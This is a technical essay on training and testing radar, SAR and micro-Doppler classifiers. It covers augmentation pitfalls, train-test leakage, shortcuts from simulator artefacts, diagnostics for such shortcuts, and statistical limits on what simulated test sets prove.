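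Rotation is riskier. In MSTAR chips, the shadow lies above the vehicle, so turning a chip by 90° moves the shadow to one side, where it could not fall under this radar geometry. The rotated chip also does not show the vehicle from a new angle, because different scattering centres would dominate if the vehicle itself had turned. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), which introduced HDANet, therefore rotates chips only by small angles.

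Flipping an MSTAR chip top to bottom puts the vehicle's shadow on the side facing the radar, which is physically impossible. Flipping it left to right keeps the shadow on the side away from the radar and shows the vehicle as if from the opposite flank. This is nearly correct for a symmetrical hull but wrong for a vehicle that carries a fuel drum on one side.

Mirroring the Doppler axis makes motion toward the radar look like motion away from it, and vice versa. *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* (2022) uses this augmentation to train a people counter, where it is harmless because the number of people in a room doesn't depend on which way they walk. But when the radar is mounted on the ceiling, a falling person moves away from it, so the mirrored copy shows a body rising and still has the label "fall".

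*Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) also stretches the Doppler axis at random. Speeds that pass the end of the axis wrap round to the other end, as they do in a real radar. Stretching can change a drone's class. If the rotor tips appear 20% faster but the blades flash at the same rate, the copy shows a drone with 20% longer blades.

A shift in time only makes a movement start earlier or later, unless it cuts off the end. Networks can need time-shifted copies in training. In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024), a small time shift made a network label "standing up" as "drinking". A shift along the frequency axis instead adds the same speed to everything, including the walls. *WISE-HAR* (2026), which recognises human movement from WiFi signals, uses frequency shifts and also rotates its spectrograms by up to 15°. In a radar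 spectrogram, that rotation would make the level lines of a hovering drone slope, as if the drone were accelerating.

Adding noise to the raw signal is more realistic than adding it to the finished image. Radar background noise is typically Gaussian in the raw signal, which is one reason *PECL* (2025) gives for adding Gaussian noise to recordings of human activities. Once processing has converted the signal to brightness, noise can't be negative and its distribution is skewed, so Gaussian noise added to the image has a texture that no receiver produces. Speckle multiplies the local brightness, so it is strong on bright ground and weak in shadow. Adding equally strong noise everywhere would fill in the shadow.

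Masking blanks out part of a spectrogram. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Time Series Classification* (2020) describes a popular version, SpecAugment, which masks stretches of time and bands of frequency, and warps the time axis. A masked stretch of time resembles a brief dropout, and masking a frequency band discourages a classifier from relying on that band alone. But the mask may cover a drone's faint rotor lines and leave an image labelled "drone" with no evidence of one. Masking also leaves a patch of exact zeros, where a real recording would contain receiver noise. *Recover from Horcrux* (2025), which masks radar spectrograms of heartbeats, adds part of the original signal back afterwards to limit the change.

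### Altering only the rare class

Even a physically correct alteration can create a shortcut if the developer applies it to some classes more than others. Developers are most tempted to do this with rare classes, such as falls in the University of Glasgow's public radar dataset. *PECL* counts 198 falls in that dataset, compared with 278 to 289 recordings of each other activity.

Suppose a developer has 900 recordings of people sitting down and 100 of falls, and adds eight noisy copies of each fall recording to balance the classes.

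| Training examples | Falls | Sitting down |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 900 |
| With added noise | 800 | 0 |

A network that labels every noisy example a fall and every clean one sitting down is right on 1,700 of the 1,800 examples, or 94.4%. Recordings in the field don't contain the added noise, so this network would miss every fall. The copies have not removed the original imbalance, because sitting down still outnumbers falls by nine to one among the clean examples. Qraitem and colleagues proved the same for synthetic images added to biased real ones.

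The remedy is to balance the classes by repetition and alter both at the same rate. In each round of training, the developer uses every fall nine times and every recording of sitting down once, and adds noise to a random half of the examples in each class. Each class then has 900 examples, about 450 of them noisy, so the presence of noise does not predict the class. The network may still memorise the 100 falls, because each is repeated nine times per round.

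Splicing can cause the same problem. *Gesture Recognition for FMCW Radar on the Edge* (2023) inserts recorded gestures into raw background recordings and fades the edges to smooth the joins. If only the gesture samples had joins, a classifier could recognize them by any trace of the joins left after fading. Splicing pieces of background into other background recordings would put joins in both classes.

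### How copies reach the test set

Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) gives as examples duplicated samples, neighbouring moments from one sequence, and the same person appearing in both the training and test sets. It also cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines.

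Suppose a developer has recordings of ten drone flights and ten bird flights, cuts each recording into 50 spectrograms, and makes three altered copies of every spectrogram. The developer wants 80% of the data for training. The table shows how the order of the steps affects the test set.

| Procedure | Test images with another version of themselves in training | Test images with a neighbouring spectrogram in training |
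|---|---|---|
| Make copies, then split at random | 99.2% | nearly 100% |
| Split at random, then make copies | 0% | 96% |
| Split by flight, then make copies | 0% | 0% |

The 99.2% is the chance that at least one of a test image's three other versions is in the training set, since all three land in the test set with a probability of only 0.2³ = 0.8%. Splitting before copying prevents this overlap, but it can still put neighbouring spectrograms, which show the same drone in the same wind a moment apart, in different sets. Only the split by flight keeps them together. It gives 16 flights with 3,200 training images and four flights with 200 unaltered test images.

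The right unit for splitting the data depends on the conditions in which the classifier will be used. A drone detector that must work at a new site needs a test set from a site not used in training, since two flights on the same afternoon share the weather and the surroundings. For a fall detector, the unit is at least the person. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset of drones recorded with radar and cameras, assigns each of its 109 recordings whole to training, validation or test. *Teaching Foundation Models to Read mmWave* (2026) divides its recordings before cutting them into five-second clips, and keeps people, rooms and sessions separate across the splits.

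Leakage in SAR datasets occurs across angle instead of time, because images at neighbouring azimuths are near-duplicates, as Shaya describes. ATRNet-STAR's random split puts 70% of the chips in the training set, so a test chip with a neighbour on each side has a 91% chance of having at least one of them in the training set. MSTAR's standard test uses a different depression angle from the training set, but *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* notes that the azimuths in the two sets are almost all identical. A typical test image therefore has a matching training image that shows the same side of the vehicle on the same grass, at a depression angle 2° higher.

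### Why memory can pass for recognition

Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, simulated leakage in data where the best possible accuracy was known to be 65%. Each segment had 20 features. One differed slightly between two classes, while the other 19 had a random offset that stayed constant within each recording and was unrelated to the class. With eight recordings per class and offsets twice as large as the noise, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) scored 99.5% when segments were split at random. It scored 51.5%, close to guessing, when the test segments came from recordings not used in training.

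The classifier had learned which recording each segment came from, and every recording has only one label. A theorem by Cover gives the probability that a linear classifier can sort N random points in p dimensions according to any fixed set of labels:

C(N, p) = 2^(1−N) × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to p − 1

With 16 recordings and 19 offset features, a linear rule can always memorise the labels. The probability that it can falls to one half at 38 recordings. More flexible classifiers can memorise the labels of more recordings, and the random forest still scored 97.2% on a random split of 64 recordings.

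Shulman found a similar effect in real recordings of the radio signals that drones exchange with their controllers. The F1 score for telling two drone models apart was 0.74 when random segments were held out for testing and 0.46 when whole recordings were held out. The recordings came from passive listening, not radar, and there were only four of each model.

### Random and grouped splits in radar studies

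Karahan and Şanlıöz (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive*, compared a random split with one that kept blocks of consecutive filenames together. They used 4,849 radar spectrograms of small aerial targets in six classes, including three types of rotor, a quadcopter and a mechanical bird. A network pretrained on photographs, with only its final classifier trained on the spectrograms, had an average recall across the classes of 97.7% on the random split and 88.6% on the blocked split. Training the whole network raised these figures to 98.9% and 89.0%.

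Exact duplicates explain little of this, since the archive contains only two pairs. In every class, consecutive files were more alike than files in random order, which suggests that the random split had put closely related files in both the training and test sets. But the grouped test used later files than the training set, and these differed from the earlier ones, so part of the drop may come from that difference. The archive doesn't record which files came from the same session, and a split by verified sessions could give a higher or lower figure.

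Splitting the data by person avoids that uncertainty. For *Human Activity Recognition using Ceiling-Mounted Multi-Radar Sensors* (2026), Prabhu, Site and Lipping recorded eight people walking, standing, sitting, picking up objects and falling. Accuracy was 74% with a random split and 68% when the training data excluded the test person.

The 68% accuracy still depends partly on a shortcut, the person's position in the room. All eight people followed the same scenario in the same room, and each activity usually took place in the same spot. Without the person's position, accuracy fell to 46% on the random split and 44% on new people, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common activity. A grouped split exposes only cues that differ between groups, so splitting by person could not expose this shortcut, because the room layout was the same for everyone.

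Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift*, re-ran a method whose reported score was 96.6% on one random split of the Glasgow data. It scored 92.1% when the training and test sets contained different people. They also switched off its augmentation, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. Another of their networks scored 94.0% on new people in the Glasgow data but only 30.9% on a dataset from a different radar, even after its final classifier had trained on ten examples per activity from that radar.

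*Rad-R* (Mallick, Yim and colleagues, 2026) reports another large drop, in a study of car radar faults such as a blocked cover or a misaligned antenna. The team made one five-minute recording of each fault at each of two severities. Networks trained on the start of every recording and tested on the end reached F1 scores above 0.98. When the team's networks were trained on one severity and tested on the other, and therefore on separate recordings, they scored between 0.49 and 0.66. The change of severity by itself makes the second test harder.

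Some of the drop probably came from networks recognising individual recordings, since a radar's phase and gain stay nearly constant within a recording. When Mallick and colleagues replaced absolute phase with the change in phase between pulses and standardised the strength of each frame, one network's score across severities rose from 0.55 to 0.61.

### Swapping the clutter

Augmentation can also target a known shortcut. Because networks trained on MSTAR can recognise vehicles by the grass around them, a developer can cut out each vehicle and its shadow and paste them onto other backgrounds. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, using 175 pieces of measured clutter. They divided the clutter into separate training and testing pools so that the new backgrounds could not leak into the test set. Networks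 trained on the original images did noticeably worse when the backgrounds were swapped, but training on varied clutter made them robust to the change.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, go a step further with the method called CFA. For each training image x, they make a copy x̃ with the same vehicle and shadow, and replace the clutter with random noise 80% of the time and with black otherwise. The network then minimises

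½ [L_class(x) + L_class(x̃)] + λ × average of w (f(x) − f(x̃))²

L_class is the vehicle classification error, and f is the set of features in the network's last convolutional layer. The final term penalises features that change when only the clutter changes, and the weight w is larger for the groups of features that change most.

The table shows results for six networks on MSTAR, with and without CFA. Losses are in percentage points. For "new clutter", Peng and colleagues pasted the test vehicles onto ground measured elsewhere, and for "brighter clutter" they made the original ground 3 decibels brighter.

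| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CFA | Loss on new clutter, ordinary | Loss on new clutter, CFA | Loss on brighter clutter, ordinary | Loss on brighter clutter, CFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 97.9% | 98.0% | 47.6 | 0.9 | 50.8 | 4.8 |
| AM-CNN | 97.7% | 97.6% | 48.9 | 0.5 | 34.6 | 3.4 |
| MVGGNet | 97.0% | 96.5% | 69.7 | −0.1 | 72.7 | 2.1 |
| ResNet18 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 56.7 | 1.1 | 51.0 | 17.5 |
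| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 72.7 | 4.8 | 68.4 | 19.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 64.8 | 3.7 | 54.4 | 21.5 |

CFA nearly eliminates the drop in accuracy on new clutter and lowers accuracy on the original test set by at most 1.3 points. The clutter's Shapley share falls from 24–44% to below 9%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the altered copies. In ResNet18, adding the alignment term to plain augmentation improved accuracy on new clutter by a little over 4 points, out of a total improvement of about 55.

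The test on new clutter is easier than a real change of scene. Peng and colleagues had to cut out the test vehicles along an outline, as they did in training, and a sharp outline shows the vehicle's shape more clearly than a real image does. The composite images also lack the radar reflections that would have bounced between the vehicle and the new ground. CFA worked less well in Jang and colleagues' experiment with simulated training images, where the clutter kept a 28% share.

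### When altered copies help

Altered copies help when they add variation that occurs in the field but is missing from the training recordings, provided that every class is altered in the same way. Such copies can weaken a shortcut that the developer hasn't noticed. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) added a row of random pixels to photographs, at one height for cats and another for dogs. Random shifts moved the row up and down without removing it, which made this cue harder for the network to learn. Shifting SAR chips should similarly weaken any cue tied to a fixed pixel.

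Augmentation usually helps most when measured examples are few. Geng and colleagues started with 20 to 30 measured images of each MSTAR vehicle and generated up to 196 new ones from each, using half-pixel shifts and small changes of azimuth computed in the phase history. A small network trained this way reached 97.6% accuracy. The measured images showed the same grass as the test images, so the accuracy doesn't measure how much the network learned about the vehicles. The computed images were less realistic for vehicles with many strong scattering centres.

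Varying a property of the training images achieves little if that property already matches the images the classifier will see in the field. Geng and colleagues trained ResNet18 on simulated SAMPLE images at several levels of contrast, and it recognised 95% of the measured vehicles. They expect no such benefit for networks trained on measured images, because the method works by covering the difference in contrast between simulated and measured images.

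## Tests for reliance on generation artefacts

To test whether a classifier relies on a generation artefact, a developer can change either the artefact or the object while keeping the other the same. Poor accuracy on measured data isn't enough to show this reliance, because a mismatch between simulated and real objects also lowers accuracy. Augmentation can weaken a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether there was one.

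| Test | What stays fixed | What changes | Result that points to a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier | Class of object | Source of the example | None by itself, since high accuracy shows only that a usable trace exists |
| Source swap | Trained network and classes | Which class is synthetic in the test set | Accuracy below chance |
| New simulator | 3D models, materials and angles | Simulator that produces the test set | Sharp fall in accuracy |
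| Parameter change | Simulator, background and noise | One physical property, such as the number of blades | Answer hardly changes |
| Planted artefact | Everything else in the data | Artefact that the developer ties to a class | Lower accuracy once the artefact is gone, which a good diagnostic should predict |

### What a source classifier can prove

A source classifier needs the same mix of classes in its synthetic examples as in its measured ones. If all the drones are simulated and all the birds are measured, a network can identify the source just by telling birds from drones.

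Let P(x) be the probability of input x among measured examples and Q(x) its probability among synthetic ones. The total variation distance between the two sources is

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same input. With equal numbers from each source, the best possible source classifier has an error of ½ Σ min[P(x), Q(x)], by the same rule as for drones and birds with overlapping signatures. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, and P and Q each sum to 1, so this error equals (1 − TV)/2. Therefore

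best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

where balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for the two sources. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use this relation to audit generated data. No trained classifier can beat the best possible one, so a balanced accuracy of a proves that TV is at least 2a − 1. At 95%, TV is at least 0.9.

TV also limits how much the error of a drone classifier can differ between the two sources. The probability of any set of inputs differs between the sources by at most TV, and the inputs that the drone classifier gets wrong are one such set. So

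|measured error − synthetic error| ≤ TV

If the total variation distance (TV) between the synthetic and measured data is 0.9, the bound only guarantees that a classifier with a 3% error on synthetic data has an error of at most 93% on measured data. A TV of 0.02 would lower that limit to 5%, but a source classifier can't show that TV is that small, because its accuracy only sets a minimum for TV. Accuracy near 50% may mean that the sources match or that the source classifier is poor. Tao and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, their estimate of TV converges faster when the sources are further apart, which is when the bound is least useful.

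The bound assumes that an input has the same correct label whichever source it came from. This assumption fails in an example from *There and Back Again* (2020), where radar simulators trained only to fool a source classifier produced images that looked realistic at first glance but did not match the scene they were meant to show. A network trained on such images would learn wrong labels even if TV were zero.

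A high score also does not prove that the class decision uses the difference between the sources. In the worked example with drones and birds, the artefact separates simulated from measured examples by 3 standard deviations, so the best source classifier scores 93.3% within either class. That score is the same whether the developer simulates all the drones and no birds or half of each, but the drone classifier recognises 10.3% of drones in the field in the first case and 69.1% in the second.

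A source classifier is more useful for finding where a simulator goes wrong. In *Deep Evaluation Metric*, Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021) trained one on radar detections of a car on an empty test site and on simulations of the same drives. It scored 82% on the test set. On a withheld drive, it recognised 92.0% of the measured frames and 88.6% of the simulated ones, so the total variation distance between the two for that drive is at least 0.81. The simulated frames it misclassified as real clustered about 27 m ahead of the radar and 5 m to the side. They suggest that either the training data had too few cars there or the simulator has a weakness there, but the errors could equally mean that the simulator is most realistic there. These results don't show whether the differences between measured and simulated data would mislead a network that classifies vehicles.

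### Swapping the sources

In a source swap, the developer keeps the trained network and reverses the sources in the test set, so a network trained on simulated drones and measured birds is tested on measured drones and simulated birds. In the worked example, accuracy falls from 94.3% to 10.3% for both classes. Accuracy this far below chance means that the network is classifying by source.

A mismatch between simulated and measured signals gives a different result from a source shortcut. The earlier classifier that learned from exaggerated rotor sidebands recognised only 30.9% of measured drones. If the simulator modelled birds correctly, the classifier would still recognise 93.3% of simulated birds, and its average on the swapped test would be 62%. The heart-ultrasound network of Raja Babu and colleagues scored nearly zero on its swapped test, which is hard to explain without a source shortcut.

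A developer who has no measured drones can still run half of the test by simulating birds, the class that already has recordings, and checking how the network classifies them. In the worked example, it would classify 89.7% of them as drones. The simulated birds have to be realistic enough that a network relying on wings and rotors would recognise them as birds.

Another version of the test needs no new data. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) studied networks that learn new classes of ordinary images in stages. At each stage, the networks trained on real images of the newest classes and generated images of the older ones. When they had to choose only among classes from the same stage, they classified real images of the older classes well. When they could choose any class, they assigned most of those images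 to the newest classes. The networks had learned to recognise the objects, but their choice of class depended more on whether an image was real or generated.

The same comparison would help explain the SAMPLE experiment where three of the ten vehicle types were simulated. If those networks recognised the three types when their outputs were restricted to those types, the data source was probably overriding what they had learned about the vehicles. If they still failed, they had not learned to recognise measured examples of those vehicles. A network trained on ten simulated types would need the same restriction for a fair comparison.

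### Testing on another simulator

A developer can also train on one simulator and test on another, using the same 3D models, materials and viewing angles. If accuracy falls sharply, the network depended on something specific to the first simulator. That could be an artefact or a real cue that the first simulator exaggerated, so the drop is less specific evidence of an artefact than a below-chance score on a source swap.

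A network's success on another simulator's images is also hard to interpret, because the two simulators can share an artefact. Camus and colleagues describe MOCEM and Salsa, an obvious pair for this test, as not radically different. A network could rely on a trace of their shared simplifications, such as the single antenna position, and do well on images from both. The false corner on the BTR60 would also appear in both sets of images, because the simulators use the same 3D models. Camus and colleagues do not report testing networks trained on one simulator's images on the other's. They plan to give Salsa a full image-formation step, which would allow one of the shared simplifications to be tested separately.

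### Changing one physical property

The most direct test changes only the object. *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures* (2022) simulated helicopter-like targets with one, two, four or six rotating blades and kept every other simulation setting the same. Background and noise are therefore the same for every class, so only the effect of the blades can distinguish the classes. A classifier could still learn errors in how the blade echoes are simulated.

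To test a trained network, the developer removes the rotor signal from a simulated drone example and leaves the noise and background unchanged. The reverse test keeps the rotor signal and replaces the artefact, for instance with recorded background noise. The table gives the results of both tests for the worked example, as the share of inputs that each classifier labels as drones.

| Test input | Classifier that also uses the artefact | Classifier that uses only the physical cue |
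|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 94.3% | 69.1% |
| Physical cue changed to the bird average | 89.7% | 30.9% |
| Artefact changed to the measured average | 10.3% | 69.1% |

The classifier that uses the artefact looks better until the developer tests it by removing cues. Removing the physical cue lowers the rate at which it predicts "drone" by less than 5 percentage points, while removing the artefact lowers that rate by 84 points.

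A developer must identify an artefact to remove it, but can change the physical cue without knowing what the artefact is. In *RadarTwin*, Bejerano, Cherian and colleagues (2026) identified one artefact of their simulator, which models household objects in a room scanned with a phone. The flat facets of a 3D model make the simulated echo of a smooth object ripple about 128 times per rotation. Real smooth objects don't produce this ripple, so the researchers measured shape using only variations of 1 to 6 cycles per rotation. Giving a can's 3D model more facets would change the ripple but barely change the can's shape, which would show whether a classifier still used the ripple.

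A developer usually can't change one property of measured data alone, but can compare examples in which a suspected cue is the same. Bejerano and colleagues did this for distance. They trained a network only on simulated rotations of 12 objects, then used it to extract features from measured rotations. A simple classifier compared each measured rotation with the average of about 14 labelled measured rotations for each object and named the right object 95.3% of the time. The objects stood at different distances from the radar, so the classifier could have used distance to identify some of them. Accuracy was still 95.3% when the choice was limited to objects at the same distance, compared with 24.8% for guessing, so distance does not explain the result.

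Cues other than generation artefacts could explain the 95.3% accuracy. Each recording lasted 300 seconds and contained about twelve rotations, so most of the labelled rotations of an object probably came from the same recording as the test rotation and shared its placement and room echoes. Simulation also contributed little to the accuracy, because the same simple classifier reached 89.7% on the original features without the network. A harder test used a radar on a moving robot and no measured labels. Accuracy on 11 objects was 23% in a squash court, compared with 9% for guessing, and no better than chance in an open atrium.

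Distance did distort another of their results. The correlation between simulated and measured features reached about 0.8 when they pooled all distances, but peaked near 0.5 at matched distances.

*Real-Time Symbol-Domain OFDM Radar in an OpenAirInterface 5G Base Station* (2026) reports a much larger effect from matching the suspected cue, which was the target's speed. It used a phone base station as a radar to tell walking from movement in a wheeled chair. The classifier was right on 84.8% of 191 short stretches of signal, even though speed was not one of its inputs. Among stretches with speeds between 0.6 and 1.0 m/s, accuracy was 58.1%, close to the 54.5% from always choosing the more common class. Much of the accuracy apparently came from differences in speed, which can affect other inputs such as the gait rate. Leaving a cue out of the inputs therefore does not necessarily stop a classifier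 from using it, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the data cover one person in one room.

### Planting an artefact

A developer can test a diagnostic by adding a known artefact to one class and checking whether the diagnostic finds it. With real artefacts, it is hard to tell whether the diagnostic is right, because nobody knows in advance whether the network uses them. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a suitable design. The artefact, such as faint noise or a small square, is associated with one class in the training set but appears equally often in both classes in the validation and test sets. The study also varies how strongly the artefact is associated with the class in training.

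Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, planted two artefacts in MSTAR images of eight vehicle types. For the first, they set one background pixel to a brightness that indicated the class. For the second, they multiplied the background by a faint noise pattern, using a different fixed pattern for each class, and left the vehicle unchanged. Their classifier was a tensor network, which is built from linked arrays of numbers and has a structure borrowed from quantum physics.

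| Training images | Accuracy on images altered in the same way | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 99.05% |
| One background pixel tied to the class | 99.3% | 92.68% |
| Background noise tied to the class | 99.86% | 82.18% |

The network trained on class-linked noise had the highest score on test images with that kind of noise and the lowest on clean images. The vehicles are identical in both test sets, so the drop of almost 18 points must come from reliance on the added noise. The network still recognised 82% of the clean images, so it had also learned a good deal about the original images.

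Scharf and colleagues tested the entropy of each pixel as a diagnostic. This entropy measures how much information the pixel shares with the rest of the trained model. It is calculated from the model's weights alone, so it needs no test images. It revealed both artefacts, and the altered pixel had by far the highest entropy in its model.

In the model trained on unaltered images, entropy was highest around the vehicle, and Scharf and colleagues conclude that this model mostly neglects the background. That conclusion is less secure because both planted artefacts stayed at fixed pixels, whereas the texture of grass could be a strong cue to the vehicle's identity even if each pixel contributes little. Masking the vehicle would be a better check, particularly as their random split probably put neighbouring views of the same vehicle on the same grass in both sets.

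Planting artefacts also works for signals that vary over time. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs at random moments only to speech recordings labelled "happy". The probability that the network ranked a happy recording above one with a different label rose from 0.761 to 0.943. A radar developer could add a brief burst of interference to drone recordings in the same way.

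### What saliency maps miss

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested saliency maps on X-rays and dog photographs by planting an artefact in one class, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the artefact, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the network's prediction switched to the artefact's class. They classed a network as relying on the artefact if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time.

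The maps marked the hospital tag when a network relied on it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. But the similarity was nearly as high, from 0.41 to 0.81, for normal networks, which ignored the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the network used it. The maps also did not reliably show the blurred background, which is more like the smooth clutter or clean noise that a simulator leaves than a tag is.

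Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog classifier was fit for use. The only explanation method that led people to reject the faulty networks consistently was one that tests a concept chosen by the user, and it did so only among people who had been told about possible artefacts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes the related criticism that most studies inspect maps one image at a time and assume that a person can see the shortcut.

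A map also shows where a cue is but not what it is. It would highlight rotor lines whether the network relied on their spacing or their unnatural sharpness. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that maps can miss sensitivity to geometric changes. For example, if a network could recognise a tank only when it was exactly centred, its map might just highlight the tank.

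Attribution maps are harder to judge for radar images because pixels outside the vehicle can be legitimate evidence. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) reports that shadows and interference spots also influence the decisions of networks trained on MSTAR.

Some newer methods do better on planted artefacts. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method for networks that combine images and text. It flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms on the shortcut-free inputs tested. It compares each explanation with those for a reference population, so it may be less suited to an artefact that every simulated drone carries, because reliance on that artefact would look normal. *Hide and Seek* (2026) increased the strength of a planted shortcut in steps. The importance its method gave to real features fell along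 with the network's accuracy on clean images (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets). None of the three variants of a competing method tracked this decline reliably on both datasets.

Developers can also test a saliency map before trusting it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work in which some maps were insensitive to the network's weights and several methods ranked pixels little better than at random. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) therefore includes networks with random weights as a control. It also compares the effect of removing the most and the least highlighted pixels, because removing the most highlighted ones should lower the score more.

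Another of its checks, which needs no map, fills in a breast lesion with the surrounding tissue and compares the drop in the network's score with the drop after filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere. A radar developer could fill in a vehicle with the surrounding clutter. If that lowered the score no more than filling in a patch of grass, the network would not be relying on the vehicle in particular.

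### Why similar images can be poor training data

Developers often judge a simulator by how closely its output matches measured data. In *HybridSim*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such similarity scores with a direct measure of usefulness. They trained an activity classifier only on simulated radar data for eight activities and tested it on measured recordings.

The table includes three common scores. PSNR depends on the average squared difference between pixels, SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for LPIPS. RF-Genesis and mmGPE are earlier simulators. The simplified version of HybridSim uses one model for both direct echoes and echoes that bounce around the room, instead of a separate model for each.

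| Simulator | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | LPIPS | Accuracy on measured data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Genesis | 20.02 | 0.218 | 0.271 | 30.7% |
| mmGPE | 20.09 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 54.2% |
| HybridSim, simplified | 19.12 | 0.252 | 0.099 | 85.6% |
| HybridSim | 22.29 | 0.262 | 0.084 | 92.1% |

PSNR is a poor guide to accuracy here. RF-Genesis and mmGPE differ by only 0.07 decibels in PSNR but by almost 24 points in accuracy, and the simplified HybridSim has the worst PSNR despite its high accuracy. Xiong and colleagues explain that moving limbs occupy a small part of the image, so the background dominates the score. SSIM and LPIPS rank all four simulators correctly by accuracy, although the small differences in SSIM give little idea of how much accuracy will change.

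SSIM was a poor guide to classifier accuracy in a test on MSTAR. *ProSR* (2026) compared methods for sharpening low-resolution radar images, using a classifier trained on the original high-resolution ones. Simple oversampling had the best SSIM, but the classifier recognised only 23.9% of its images. ProSR's own method had the best LPIPS, and the classifier recognised 88.4% of its images. LPIPS therefore did well in both comparisons, but two comparisons are too few to show that it is reliable, and neither tested whether it can detect an artefact tied to one class.

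Accuracy on measured data is a better guide to usefulness, but it also depends on the test setup. HybridSim learned its settings from measured recordings of another person doing the same activities in the same room. The simulated training data also appear to reproduce the movements in the test recordings, so the 92.1% accuracy is probably higher than it would be for new movements.

Xiong and colleagues also found that accuracy fell to 72.8% when they left out the simulated receiver noise. They attribute this to the classifier fitting an unrealistically clean background. The background was equally clean for every activity, so it could not have predicted the class, and a mismatch between training and test data is a more likely explanation. But without noise, the classifier could also have learned faint traces specific to one activity that noise would have hidden. Testing the classifier trained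 without noise on new noise-free data from a different simulator would help to distinguish these two explanations.

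## Evaluating safety-critical systems trained on generated data

Much of the evidence that a system is safe enough to use may come from a simulator, as its training data did. For self-driving vehicles, the usual reason is that testing every driving scenario on public roads would be impractical and sometimes unsafe (Highways News, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*). In drone surveillance, Ahmad and colleagues expect adversaries to keep adapting their drones to make them harder to detect, so a radar will encounter drones that nobody could have recorded in advance. For a large missile attack, evaluators have no recordings to use.

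### Testing with the simulator used for training

Testing a classifier on drones from the simulator that generated its training drones is circular, because both sets carry the same artefacts. Suppose an evaluator requires 90% accuracy on a test with simulated drones and measured birds. In the earlier worked example, the classifier that relies mostly on the artefact passes with 94.3%, while the one that uses only the physical cue fails with 69.1%, even though it recognises almost seven times as many drones in the field.

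Evaluation can also become circular before the final test if synthetic data influence when training stops. White and colleagues tested their bird and drone networks on measured data, but they kept the version of each network with the highest combined score on the training and validation images. In the synthetic runs, both sets contained simulated large drones, which made up about 87% of the drone images used for validation. This selection favoured versions that fitted the simulated rotor lines, which may have contributed to the loss of drone recall. A measured validation set would have avoided this.

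### What 3,000 correct answers prove

Suppose that a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%. A single error would raise it to 0.16%.

The limit applies only to the population the trials were drawn from. Suppose the artefact in the worked example separated drones from birds by 8 standard deviations instead of 3. On test data made in the same way as the training data, the classifier would make one error in about 36,000 examples, so it would have a 92% chance of getting all 3,000 right. In the field, it would recognise about one drone in 21,000. Running more simulated trials would give a more precise estimate of the error rate on simulated data, but it would not show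 how rarely the classifier recognises drones in the field.

In principle, an evaluator could extend the limit to measured data by adding the total variation distance between the two sources, but a source classifier can't prove that this distance is small.

The trials must also be independent, and images from the same flight are not. The test set in the urban study had 1,818 drone images from only 57 flights. For a network that classified them all correctly, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.16% if each image counted as a trial and 5.1% if each flight did.

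Developers can vary the angle, noise and background in every simulated image, which makes it harder to notice how few independent trials the images provide. Three thousand images made from ten 3D models provide only ten trials of whether such models match real vehicles closely enough. If all the images come from one simulator, they provide only one trial of whether its physics is adequate.

A few measured examples can reveal more than thousands of simulated ones. The artefact-based classifier in the original worked example recognises 10.3% of measured drones. Three independent drone flights would almost certainly expose it, because its chance of recognising all three is about 0.1%.

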